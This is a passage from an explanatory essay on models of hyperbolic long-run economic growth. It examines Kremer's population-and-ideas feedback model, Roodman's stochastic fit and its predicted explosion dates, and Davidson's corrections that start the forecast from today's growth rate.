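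McEvedy and Jones's figure for the year 1 falls in this period. If they had chosen a higher one, the data would show less growth over the next thousand years, or none. Their preference for a steadily rising curve doesn't necessarily favour hyperbolic growth, which requires a rising growth rate rather than a constant one. But it tends to smooth away real collapses and recoveries, which Roodman's model uses to estimate how random growth has been. If McEvedy and Jones removed some of these, the model will underestimate that randomness.

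## Why would a larger economy grow faster, and why did the acceleration stop?

The standard explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop between people and ideas. Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent anyone else from using it. Any number of farmers can use the knowledge of how to make a plough, even though only one at a time can use the plough itself. Discovering that knowledge also takes the same amount of work however many farmers use it.

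A larger population has more people who might discover something useful, so it finds more ideas each year. Each idea can spread to everyone, which raises output. While most people live near subsistence, the extra output allows more children to survive, and the population grows. The larger population then has more potential inventors, so growth speeds up.

The loop operates among all the people who share ideas, usually a larger group than the population of one country. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was richer because it had the skills and institutions to use other countries' inventions.

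### From the loop to an equation

Kremer derives hyperbolic growth from the loop in a few lines. Output, Y, depends on the level of technology, A, and on population, p. The amount of land is fixed, so it drops out:

Y = A·p^α

The exponent α is below 1, which means that doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles output. Income per person is A·p^(α−1), and it falls as the population rises. Kremer assumes that population adjusts at once until income is at the subsistence level, ȳ. Population is then

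p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

and its growth rate is 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that inventions improve technology by a given percentage. If g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate g·p. Putting the two parts together gives

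population growth rate = g·p / (1−α)

The population growth rate is therefore proportional to population. This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1, the value von Foerster and his students had found by fitting a curve. Output follows the same path, because income per person stays at subsistence. If technology improved at a constant rate instead, population would grow exponentially.

The value of B changes if inventing gets easier or harder as technology advances. A more general research equation is

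dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ

The exponent ψ (psi) is above 1 if inventors help one another and below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes the effect of existing technology. If φ is 1, a given number of people improve technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, they add the same absolute amount, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total. Repeating the derivation gives

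B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

If ψ = 1, φ = 0 and α = 2/3, then B = 2/3. So growth can be hyperbolic even when ideas are getting harder to find, as long as the number of people looking for them grows fast enough.

One objection is that some very populous countries, such as China and India, have been poor and produced little research. Kremer accepts that poor people may have less opportunity to invent, so a baby boom that lowered incomes could reduce the total number of inventions. But if land accounts for a third of output, the total falls only when each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Population in his model also grows because technology has improved, so income doesn't fall as population rises.

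### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the equation on 37 intervals between 1 million BCE and 1990, comparing the population growth rate in each interval with the population at its start. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The relation no longer holds. It predicts growth of 4% a year for the 2019 population of 7.6 billion, but the actual rate was about 1%.

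Kremer then estimated the exponent, B, from the data. Using data to 1960, before population growth slowed, he got 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, which is about two standard errors above the simple model's value of 1. That regression gives more weight to longer intervals, and adding the last two intervals lowers the estimate to 1.03. Without the weights, the estimates are 0.91 for the data to 1960 and 1.43 for the full set. Kremer advises caution about all four estimates because a wide range of exponents fits nearly as well. Roodman later used a different statistical method and got about 0.5 for population. These results are much stronger evidence that B is positive than that it has any particular value, and the explosion date depends on the value.

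Chance errors in ancient population figures tend to hide the relation Kremer was looking for, which makes them less damaging to his case. If a figure is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so a small population appears next to rapid growth. Kremer adds that if McEvedy and Jones filled any gaps by exponential interpolation, this would also work against his model, because the growth rate along an exponential curve doesn't depend on population.

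Technology might also accelerate without population growth. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) models a stock of tools in which any combination of existing tools may give rise to a new one. In one example, 10 tools yield about one new tool every ten units of time, while by the paper's formula 1,000 tools would yield about 21,000 in a single unit. Starting from 10 tools, the number grows slowly for most of the time but becomes infinite after 242 units on average. If tools can also disappear, the process is certain to end in either explosion or extinction.

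The tool model matches the shape of the long record without including population, but Kremer has a good argument against explanations of this type. If population had no effect on research, φ would have to be about 4 to reproduce the historical pattern, and each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but growth did not rise eightfold. The tool model could still fit this evidence if each new tool now adds less to output than earlier ones did, but then the number of tools would no longer explain economic growth.

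### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer's other test uses regions that lost contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised sea levels and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If they all began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people and should have advanced faster.

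By 1500 the ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Australia came third, with a population of hunters and gatherers. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, with about 680 square kilometres of land, the population had died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

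Kremer also calculated how densely each region should have been populated. He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and chose the research productivity that matches the Old World's actual population density.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
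| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The equation correctly predicts almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania, but it predicts less than a sixth of the estimated population density in the Americas. The table's figure of 14 million people for the Americas is at the low end of estimates, and a higher figure would make the error larger. The calculation also needs a growth effect per person more than six times as strong as the one in Kremer's regression on world population.

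The ranking is better evidence than the densities. Kremer points out that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. But the sample is small, and large landmasses differ from small ones in ways other than population. For example, they are likely to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking.

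### An economy that reinvests in everything

Kremer's model has only technology, people and land. Roodman's theoretical model adds capital, such as tools and buildings, and people's skills, and it lets output increase all of them. In his illustrative version, output is

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3

where A is technology, K is capital, P is population and H is skills. Natural resources have the remaining exponent of 0.1, but their quantity is fixed at 1, so they drop out of the formula.

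The stock of each input, x, changes according to

dx/dt = s·A^φ·Y + δ·x

The first term is reinvestment. A share of output, s, goes into the input, and A^φ says how the level of technology affects the yield. The second term is loss through wear, forgetting or death, so δ is negative. Roodman chose these values for illustration:

| Input | Exponent in output | Share reinvested (s) | Yearly loss | φ |
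|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1 | 0.025 | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| Capital | 0.3 | 0.25 | 3% | 0 |
| Population | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2% | −0.1 |
| Skills | 0.3 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.1 |

The −0.5 means that a given amount of research spending adds less to technology as technology advances. Research spending comes out of output, which already rises with A, so −0.5 here corresponds to +0.5 in Kremer's equation. The values for population and skills reflect parents' choice to have fewer, better-educated children as technology improves.

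Roodman ran two simulations in which population starts at 1 and the other three inputs share a lower starting value. When that value is 0.03117, the economy barely changes for thousands of years and then explodes around 1800, a date Roodman arranged by his choice of starting point. When the value is 0.3% lower, at 0.03107, losses outpace reinvestment and the economy shrinks away. No known formula gives the explosion date for such a system, so finding the date requires simulation.

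Neither economy settles into steady growth, and a little algebra explains why. Dividing the equation for dx/dt by x gives the input's growth rate, s·A^φ·Y/x + δ. This is constant only if x grows at the same rate as A^φ·Y. Let G be the growth rate of output and a the growth rate of technology. In steady growth, capital must grow at G, population at G − 0.1a and skills at G + 0.1a. The production formula then gives

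G = a + 0.9·G, so a = 0.1·G

The equation for technology itself requires

a = G + φ·a, so G = (1−φ)·a

Both can hold only if G = 0.1·(1−φ)·G. Either growth is zero or φ is exactly −9. Any other value rules out steady growth.

Economists avoid this problem by making at least one input exogenous, meaning that its growth rate is set outside the model. With that rate fixed, the other inputs can settle at growth rates proportional to it. In the standard model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, technology and the workforce are both assumed to grow at constant rates, and the model's steady growth follows from that assumption.

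When every input is endogenous, meaning that it depends on output, Roodman shows that a constant level of output is unstable if

Σα·φ + (1 − φ_A)·(Σα − 1) > 0

Here Σα is the sum of all the exponents in the output formula, Σα·φ is the sum of each exponent multiplied by that input's φ, and φ_A is the φ for technology. The economy is unstable if the combined returns to all inputs outweigh the rising difficulty of research. An unstable economy explodes or decays depending on where it starts. In the illustrative economy, Σα is 1.9 and Σα·φ equals φ_A, because the terms for population and skills cancel. The condition becomes φ_A > −9.

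That allows for ideas getting much harder to find. Roodman recalculated φ_A from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' data on American research between 1930 and 2015 and got about −3. At that value, each time technology doubles, a given research budget adds an eighth as much to technology as before. At −9, it would add 1/512 as much.

The margin is smaller than it looks, though, because the threshold of −9 depends on the exponent of 0.1 on natural resources. If we raise that exponent to 0.25 and lower the other three equally, the threshold rises to −3, the value Roodman calculated. Kremer's generous estimate of land's share in a farming economy was a third.

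### When explosion turns into collapse

Roodman also tried letting the economy use up its natural resources. In this version, resources start at 1 and renew by 0.1% a year, but every unit of output consumes 0.01 units of them. At first they accumulate, which makes the takeoff come about a thousand years earlier. As output then shoots up, it consumes resources much faster than they renew, so the stock plummets and output quickly falls to zero.

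The people in this simulation don't respond to scarcity by conserving resources or finding substitutes, and Roodman hopes the simulation is unrealistic. It is useful as a reply to critics who reject accelerating models because they produce infinities, since it shows that an economy can have the same feedback loops and never reach infinite output. But it also weakens the case for treating an explosion date as the date of a boom, because a small change in the assumptions turns the boom into a crash.

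### The break in the loop

Kremer's fuller model accounts for the time population takes to respond to a rise in income, and this delay eventually ends the acceleration. Income per person stays constant only if population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so faster technological progress requires faster population growth. Population grows faster only at higher incomes, so income rises slowly until it brings on the demographic transition, after which population growth falls as income rises.

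Davidson dates the transition to about 1880, and growth in income per person in the richest economies stopped rising around 1900. The change came later for the world as a whole, and population growth peaked in the 1960s. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

After the transition, new ideas still raised output, but more output no longer led to more people. Roodman's illustrative model doesn't capture this change. Its φ of −0.1 for population makes children somewhat more expensive as technology advances, but higher output per person still makes population grow faster.

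We can break the link in his equations by letting population grow at a rate, n, set outside the model. If nothing else changes, the threshold for explosion moves from −9 to about −1.6. With φ_A at −3, the economy can grow steadily, at about 2.1 times the rate of population growth. If population grows by 1% a year, output grows by 2.1% and income per person by 1.1%.

But the economy still explodes if φ_A is −0.5, Roodman's illustrative value, because capital, skills and technology are enough to sustain the acceleration without population. So the demographic transition explains the end of the acceleration only if ideas are also getting harder to find at a fairly high rate, and American research data suggest that they are. Davidson's explanation also depends on both conditions. It implies that acceleration could resume if some other input began to increase with output as population once did,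 and he thinks advanced AI could be that input.

### One research equation for both eras

Semi-endogenous growth models combine these two conditions. Charles Jones, who published the best-known version in 1995, argued that φ in the research equation is below 1. Dividing that equation by A, with ψ at 1, gives

technology growth rate = g·p / A^(1−φ)

If the number of people stays the same, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. To keep that rate constant, p must grow (1−φ) times as fast as A. The steady growth rate of technology is therefore n/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of population or, more precisely, of the number of researchers. Adding researchers raises the level of technology, but sustaining its growth requires their number to keep growing. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate of φ is −2.1, so research effort must rise by 3.1% a year to keep technology improving by 1% a year.

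Kremer used an example to show that one such equation can describe both eras. He set φ at 2/5 and ψ at 6/5, with α at 2/3. While income stays at subsistence, B is

6/5 − (1/3)·(3/5) = 1

and growth is hyperbolic. Once population grows by 1% a year for reasons of its own, the same equation gives steady technological growth of

(6/5)·1% / (3/5) = 2%

The explanation requires a change only in what determines population, not in the nature of research. But Kremer chose his two exponents to match these two facts, so the match doesn't test the theory.

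*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999, published in final form in 2001) simulates economic history from 25,000 BCE onward, with both technology and family size determined inside the model. According to the notes in the 1999 version, the population figures come from Kremer, so the results are not independent evidence about the distant past. They do show that a semi-endogenous model can be made to follow both the acceleration and the modern period.

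If population stops growing, these models predict a slowdown. With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps advancing, but its growth rate declines towards zero. Starting from 2% a year, the rate halves after 1/((1−φ)·0.02) years, which is 83 years with Kremer's φ of 2/5 and 16 with Bloom's −2.1. If the population shrinks at a steady percentage rate, technology eventually approaches a ceiling. Societies can postpone the slowdown by moving a larger share of their workers into research, but that share can't exceed 100%. Davidson therefore considers stagnation this century highly plausible, along with explosive growth.

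### Which pattern needs explaining?

Roodman accepts much of this but thinks it explains the modern record poorly. Because ideas are nonrival, models of this kind easily produce acceleration, but they produce constant growth only when something outside them is already growing at a constant rate. Jones has suggested population as the most natural candidate, because biological reproduction tends to make it grow exponentially. Roodman objects that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same rate.

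Defenders of the semi-endogenous view can answer that the number of researchers matters more than the number of people, and that Americans also use ideas from abroad. Davidson reports that the number of researchers grew exponentially over the past 80 years while growth in income per person stayed constant, as the theory requires. But Roodman is still partly right, because population growth was slowing, so researchers must have become a rising share of the population. The theory doesn't explain why that share rose at the pace needed to keep growth steady.

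Roodman also doubts that ideas have been getting harder to find for long. His one-variable fit to the output record since 10,000 BCE implies a φ_A of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so a given research budget has produced roughly the same advance throughout. That inference assumes that output still feeds back into every input, including population, so it describes the era before the demographic transition much better than the present. The estimate of −3 from modern research data is more relevant for forecasting this century.

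His argument is a good reason to doubt that growth will stay near its present rate indefinitely, but it isn't a reason to expect acceleration rather than a slowdown. With population growth falling and φ_A near −3, his equations give a slowdown.

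## How widely do the predicted dates spread, and what moves them?

Roodman's preferred fit gives a median explosion date of 2047, but that date is uncertain for three reasons. Chance affects history, so a range of dates would remain even if we knew the model's parameters exactly. Roodman also had to estimate those parameters from 36 uncertain output figures. Finally, he had to choose an equation, a starting date and a spacing for the data, and other reasonable choices give other dates. His published ranges leave out this last source of uncertainty, which is the largest.

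### Chance within one fitted model

Roodman's model adds continuous random shocks and a small depreciation term to the hyperbolic equation. He works with X = y^(−B), which falls as output rises and reaches zero at the explosion. The probability that X has reached zero by a given date comes from the gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities. If p is the probability that the explosion has happened, the wait is

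t_p = −ln(1 − b·X₀/(a·q)) / b

Here X₀ is the value of X in 2019, a measures the size of the shocks, and b reflects depreciation. A gamma variable falls below q with probability 1 − p. The probability is 1 − p rather than p because q is in the denominator, so a higher q means a shorter wait.

Roodman reports the result only for the median, but his estimates are enough to calculate the other percentiles. In the preferred fit, b is so small that the wait is almost exactly X₀/(a·q), and X₀/a is about 651. The gamma distribution has a shape parameter of 23.78.

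| Percentile | q | Wait from 2019 (years) | Explosion date (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 30.2 | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 50th | 23.4 | 27.8 | 2047 |
| 90th | 17.8 | 36.6 | 2056 |

Chance alone gives the predicted date an 80% range of 15 years. The range extends further on the late side because a run of bad luck leaves the economy smaller, and a smaller economy grows more slowly.

The shape parameter measures how strong the trend is compared with the shocks. As a rule of thumb, the spread is the wait divided by the square root of the shape parameter, or about 20% of the wait here.

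The equation also sets how large the shocks are for an economy of any given size. Over a year, their effect on the growth rate has a standard deviation of σ·y^(B/2), where σ is a constant. With Roodman's estimates, that is about 10 percentage points for an economy of the 2019 size, but annual growth in his data has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950. He chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misjudge how random growth has been. It makes present-day growth far more erratic in the model than in reality, which accounts for part of the 15-year spread.

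### What the margin of ±16 years measures

Roodman's blog post gives the date 2047 with a 95% confidence range of ±16 years. The range applies to the estimated median, the date by which an explosion is 50% likely. The estimate has a standard error of 8.1 years, and a 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or 16 years. If the equation is right, the median probably lies between 2031 and 2063. The explosion could still come well before or after the median, so the range does not mean there is a 95% chance of an explosion between those years.

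More and better output data would narrow the margin of error on the median date, but would not reduce the spread that comes from chance. Similarly, measuring more people gives a more precise estimate of a population's average height without reducing how much height varies from person to person.

A forecast of the explosion date needs both. Roodman's simulations include both, but he shows the results as bands of output over time and gives no percentiles for the explosion date.

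We can get a rough idea of the percentiles by treating both kinds of error as percentages of the 27.8-year wait. The standard error of the median is 29% of it, and the spread from chance is about 21%. If the two are independent, they combine to

√(0.29² + 0.21²) = 0.36

or 36%. The 10th and 90th percentiles then fall around 2037 and 2063. A 95% range on the same basis runs from about 2033 to 2075, so the mistaken reading of ±16 years cuts off more than a decade at the late end.

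The table compares these dates with Davidson's percentiles for the first year of 30% growth in the same model.

| Event | 10th | 50th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of 30% growth | 2034 | 2043 | 2065 |
| Explosion, chance only (calculated) | 2041 | 2047 | 2056 |
| Explosion, chance and parameter error (rough calculation) | 2037 | 2047 | 2063 |

Davidson's 80% range is 31 years wide, twice the width that chance alone produces, so it very probably includes parameter error too. The rough calculation's range is too narrow at the late end. Growth has to reach 30% before output can explode, so the 90th percentile for the explosion should be later than 2065, Davidson's 90th percentile for 30% growth. The rough calculation treats errors as symmetrical in percentage terms, which understates how much a low value of B delays the explosion.

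### A small error because the wait is short

The standard error is only eight years, in a model that covers twelve thousand, because the forecast starts in 2019, close to the predicted explosion. When the same fit starts with the output of 10,000 BCE, the median explosion date is 1527 CE, with a standard error of 3,263 years. That is 28% of the wait, almost the same percentage as for the forecast from 2019.

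The model is therefore no more precise about our future than about all of history since the last ice age. Its error in years is small only because the fitted curve puts us so close to the predicted date of explosive growth.

### Medians from other data

Roodman repeated the fit with several other sets of figures. He tried starting at 1 million BCE, using every annual figure after 1950 instead of one per decade, scaling the older output figures up or down, and switching to De Long's series. He also fitted population alone.

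The remaining time is roughly 1/(B × growth rate), so each median and its B imply a growth rate for the last year of the data. The table includes this calculated rate. For the output fits that end in 2019, it is well above the actual rate of about 3%.

| Data | B | Implied growth rate | Median explosion date | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output from 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.518 | 4.7% | 2060 | 9 |
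| Output from 1 million BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.630 | 7.3% | 2041 | 7 |
| Output from 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.429 | 4.3% | 2073 | 14 |
| Output from 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 (preferred) | 0.552 | 6.5% | 2047 | 8 |
| Preferred data, older figures scaled down | 0.492 | 6.6% | 2050 | not given |
| Preferred data, older figures scaled up | 0.616 | 6.8% | 2043 | not given |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.595 | 5.4% | 2031 | not given |
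| De Long's output figures, ending in 2000 | 0.517 | 8.8% | 2022 | not given |
| Population from 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.558 | 1.2% | 2175 | 48 |

The four main output fits have medians from 2041 to 2073. Roodman only "mildly" prefers the one that gives 2047. If we weight all four equally, which is arbitrary, and allow for chance within each, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are about 2039, 2055 and 2074. Parameter error would widen this range.

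### Annual or ten-yearly figures

Among the main output fits, using annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 has the largest effect, moving the median predicted date from 2047 to 2073. Both sets of figures cover the same years and come from the same sources.

If the model were correct, the spacing would hardly matter, because the fitting method accounts for the time between figures. But the model assumes that the next change in output depends only on the present level, whereas real economies have booms and recessions around a trend. Growth tends to be slower after an unusually good year and faster after a bad one, which in annual data looks as though higher output causes slower growth. Since the annual figures all come from the recent period, when output is highest, they pull down the estimate of B.

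Roodman uses this argument to justify the ten-yearly figures, and it is a good one for the business cycle. But we would also expect a lower B if growth had stopped accelerating after 1950. The annual figures contain 69 years of evidence about that period, and thinning them out removes some of it along with the noise. B could therefore be too low in the annual fits, but it doesn't follow that the whole 26-year difference is an error.

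About 8 years of the delay come from the fall in B from 0.552 to 0.429, if the implied growth rate is held at 6.5%. The other 18 years come from the fall in the implied rate to 4.3%, which is closer to the world economy's actual growth rate.

### The oldest figures

Starting at 1 million BCE adds only three observations, but it makes the median 13 years earlier in the annual data and 6 years earlier in the ten-yearly data. Output in those early figures is tiny, and growth averages only about 0.0003% a year between 1 million and 300,000 BCE. Adding this long period of low output and slow growth makes growth appear to depend more strongly on output, which raises B.

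Roodman prefers to leave this period out because he thinks language changed how growth works. Before people could talk, a better way to make a handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. If so, one set of parameters can't describe both periods.

The choice matters even more for what the model implies about the past. With annual data from 1 million BCE, the probability that output would never explode, starting from its level at that time, is 98%, which implies that civilisation arose by luck. With ten-yearly data the probability is 61%. If the data start in 10,000 BCE instead, the probability of no explosion from that date is 15% with annual data and less than one in a billion with ten-yearly data. Although the four fits differ this much about the past, they all make an eventual explosion practically certain when they start from the output of 2019.

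Scaling the older output figures has a much smaller effect. Lowering them makes early growth faster, because output then has further to rise to reach its modern level. This weakens the contrast between ancient and modern growth, so B falls and the predicted explosion comes later. Raising them does the opposite. The implied growth rate hardly changes in either case, so almost all of the shift in the date comes from the change in B.

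### The newest figures

The date is more sensitive to the last two observations than to this rescaling of the ancient ones. With data ending in 2000, the median predicted date is 2031. Adding the figures for 2010 and 2019 moves it to 2047, so 19 more years of data delay it by 16 years.

This is because growth was slower than the earlier fit implied. Output would have grown nearly fivefold between 2000 and 2019 on a hyperbolic curve with a B of 0.595 that explodes in 2031, but it doubled in Roodman's figures.

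De Long's series gives an even earlier date, 2022, although its B is lower. A lower B by itself would delay the explosion, so the curve fitted to his figures must grow much faster at the end. If Roodman used the version of the series that adjusts for new kinds of goods, the adjustment could explain this faster growth, because it raises growth only after 1800.

The year 2022 passed without an explosion, but that alone doesn't refute the fit, because 2022 was its median date, with a 50% chance of a later one. The growth rate is stronger evidence against it. On a path to an explosion in 2022, the world economy would have grown about 19% in 2012, but it grew 3.5%.

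### Population

The fit to population gives a median date of 2175, with a 95% margin of about 93 years on either side. Its B is 0.558, almost the same as for output, so the scale effect can't explain why this date is 128 years later than the one for output.

The difference comes from the growth rate. World population was growing by about 1% a year in 2019, and the fitted curve implies 1.2%. At that rate and with the same B, the wait is more than five times as long as it is for output. Roodman attributes the late date to the worldwide fall in fertility, which the data to 2019 include. Von Foerster and his students, who fitted much the same equation before that fall, predicted 2026.

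The population fit also shows that chance spreads the dates more widely when the wait is longer. Its gamma distribution has a shape of 39.3, which gives a relative spread of 16%, smaller than for output. But the wait is so long that the 80% range from chance alone is about 65 years wide.

Roodman considers output more suitable for this model than population, because people can reinvest part of what they produce in tools, skills and research. In a model of population alone, people are the only source of more people. The population model's date of 2175 is therefore poor evidence about when output might explode, but it shows how much the predicted date depends on which measure of human progress we extrapolate.

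### Why the fits to income per person fail

Roodman also fitted his model to income per person, both for the world and for France, which he uses to represent the most advanced economies. With a 2019 start, the median explosion date is 2028 for the world and 2065 for France. When started from the incomes of 10,000 BCE, the same fits give absurd results, with the median path exploding in 6822 BCE for the world and 6674 BCE for France.

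This happens because world income per person barely rises for most of the series and then grows more than thirteenfold after 1820. The equation needs a strong scale effect to reproduce such a sudden rise. The estimate of B for the world is 1.70, so doubling income more than triples the growth rate.

With an effect this strong, income can't stay low and steady for long. The fitted equation has a balance point at $266 a year, below which depreciation outweighs growth. The $400 assumed for 10,000 BCE is above that point, so income tends to rise, and each rise speeds up the next. On the median path, income explodes after only about 3,200 years.

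Real incomes stayed low for far longer because extra output mostly went into supporting more people. Modeling that requires at least two variables, income and population, and Roodman's model has one. A more basic problem is that societies reinvest output, whereas income per person is a ratio. The 2028 date therefore deserves no weight, even though its standard error of five years is the smallest of any fit in the paper.

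### Why a narrow range can be wrong

The standard error can be so small because its calculation assumes that the equation is correct. Von Foerster and his students made the same assumption when they calculated a margin of 5.5 years around their predicted date of 2026.

A narrower spread can come with a worse fit, as it does in the two fits with annual output data. Chance produces a relative spread of 14% in the fit that begins in 1 million BCE and 10% in the fit that begins in 10,000 BCE, compared with 20% in the preferred fit. Roodman tested all these fits by checking where each output figure fell in the distribution the model predicted from the previous figure. If a model is correct, these positions should be spread evenly over the percentiles and show no pattern over time.

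Both annual fits fail the test of even spread. The ten-yearly fits pass it, but Roodman cautions that this may only be because they have about a third as many observations, which makes a failure harder to detect. All four fail the test for patterns over time. For long periods, including the nineteenth century, growth was faster than the preferred model implies, and then it was slower for decades after 1960. Since the model treats shocks as independent, it can't represent such long runs, and its ranges don't allow for the possibility that the current slow run will continue.

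The 80% range due to chance is 2041 to 2056 for the preferred fit and 2066 to 2081 for the same data with annual figures after 1950. These ranges don't overlap, so anyone who saw only one would greatly underestimate how uncertain the date is.

Roodman compared each fit with a version in which growth is exponential, and he could decisively reject that version. This rules out a single constant growth rate for the whole record, but not growth that accelerated for thousands of years and then stopped accelerating, or growth that moved between several constant rates.

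The similar dates from other equations add little support. Davidson reports that many simple curves fitted to the same output data reach 30% growth within a few decades. Each tenfold rise in growth took much less time than the one before, so any smooth curve that continues this pattern will soon reach 30%. The curves agree because they share the data and the disputed assumption that the pattern continues.

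A forecast has to combine the model's dates with a judgement about how likely the model is to be right. Suppose someone gives the preferred fit a 20% chance of being right and expects no explosion if it is wrong. The probability of an explosion by 2047 is then 20% of 50%, or 10%. By 2056 it is 18%, using the range from chance alone. It never exceeds 20%, so this person's forecast has no median date. Improving the estimate of B or narrowing the range around 2047 would barely change these probabilities, while raising the weight on the model from 20% to 40% would double them.

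## What happens to the dates when the forecast starts from today's growth rate?

Roodman's model calculates growth from the size of the world economy, not from its current growth rate. The model's median growth rate for 2019 is 7.1%, according to a 2021 review by Davidson, Roodman's colleague at the research and grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. But over the previous two decades the world economy had grown by about 3.5% a year, and the richest economies by about 2%. If the forecast starts from either of those rates, the median date for 30% growth moves from 2043 to between about 2075 and 2140.

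### Why the model gives 7%

When B is 0.55, the growth rate doubles each time output grows by a factor of 3.5. World growth averaged roughly 3% in the twentieth century, when output was much smaller than it is now, so a curve fitted to the whole record gives a much higher growth rate at today's output.

Davidson finds two reasons why the model's median growth for 2020 to 2040 is higher than actual growth from 2000 to 2020. The first is that output will be larger, and historically growth has been faster when output was larger. The second is that the model treats the slow growth of 2000 to 2020 as bad luck with no bearing on the next twenty years, so its median forecast returns immediately to the fitted curve. Growth in one period usually resembles growth in the period before it, which statisticians call serial correlation. The model leaves this out, which raises its figure for 2019 to 7.1%.

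This matters because growth accelerates slowly at first. The growth rate must double 1.8 times to go from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to go from 7% to 24%. By the remaining-time formula, the first rise takes 65 years and the second takes 18. A forecast that starts at 7% therefore leaves out the slower half of those doublings.

### Two corrections

Davidson's simpler correction keeps Roodman's model but multiplies its growth rate at every step by 2/7, so that growth in 2020 is 2%. Everything then takes three and a half times as long, so the explosion comes after 97 years instead of 27.8, in about 2116. Growth passes 30% about six years earlier, in 2110, which is also the median date Davidson found by simulation.

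His other correction, the growth multiplier, is a new model. Davidson divides the historical record into periods in which output grew by a factor of 1.6, then divides the average growth rate in each period by the rate in the period before. If growth was 2% in one period and 3% in the next, the multiplier is 1.5. To project the future, the model picks one of these multipliers at random and applies it to the latest growth rate. Output grows at the new rate until it has increased by another factor of 1.6, and then the model picks again.

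Growth still tends to accelerate in this model, because historically the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled. If the growth rate starts at 3.5% and rises by exactly 40% per doubling, it passes 30% after seven doublings, which take about 65 years. But the acceleration now begins from the actual growth rate, and a slow period lowers growth in every later period.

The table compares the resulting dates for the first year of 30% growth, using Davidson's preferred settings and recent world growth.

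| Probability that 30% growth has begun | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2093 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| 90% | 2065 | not reached |

The growth multiplier moves the median date by 50 years but the 10th percentile by only two years. Some historical multipliers are large, and picking a few of those in a row soon brings growth to 30% from any reasonable starting point. Multipliers below 1 lower growth permanently, and slower growth also lengthens the wait until the next pick. In 15% of the simulated futures, growth never reaches 30%.

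The preferred settings also give recent periods more weight. A period's weight falls by 10% for each halving of output going back in time, so 1940 counts for 73% as much as 2000, and 3000 BCE for 23%. This delays the median by 10 years. A cut of 20% per halving delays it by 46 years, and a cut of 30% by 190. Davidson considers a cut of 20% or more unreasonable, because the last 50 years would then dominate a forecast that covers a much longer time. The objection is fair if the same process has driven growth throughout, but someone who thinks the process changed when richer people began having fewer children has good reason to discount the older periods heavily.

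### Which growth rate to start from

With a starting rate of 2%, the growth multiplier gives median dates between 2120 and 2140, depending on the length of the periods. With 3.5%, Davidson's corrected median is about 2075. The next table shows a similar pattern for the remaining-time formula. The table's middle columns are calculated with B at 0.55, counting from 2020.

| Growth in 2020 | Years to explosion | Explosion date | First year of 30% growth | Davidson's median for 30% growth |
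|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 26 | 2046 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 52 | 2072 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 91 | 2111 | 2105 | 2110 to 2140 |

The formula leaves out random shocks and parameter error, so it doesn't match the simulations exactly. But it shows that the starting rate alone explains most of the delay.

The case for 2% is that much of the world's growth comes from poorer countries catching up with richer ones, which can't continue once they have caught up. Roodman notes that growth at the frontier is the only permanent source of growth in world income per person. Catch-up growth is fading in China, for example, where the economy grew by 8.3% a year between 2008 and 2017 and by 5.0% in 2025. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects 3.3% for 2031.

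However, Roodman fitted his equation to world output, which was growing at 3.5%, not 2%. The date of about 2075 is therefore comparable with his forecast, since both use world output. The later dates make sense if you expect catch-up growth to fade before any acceleration begins.

### The record since 2019

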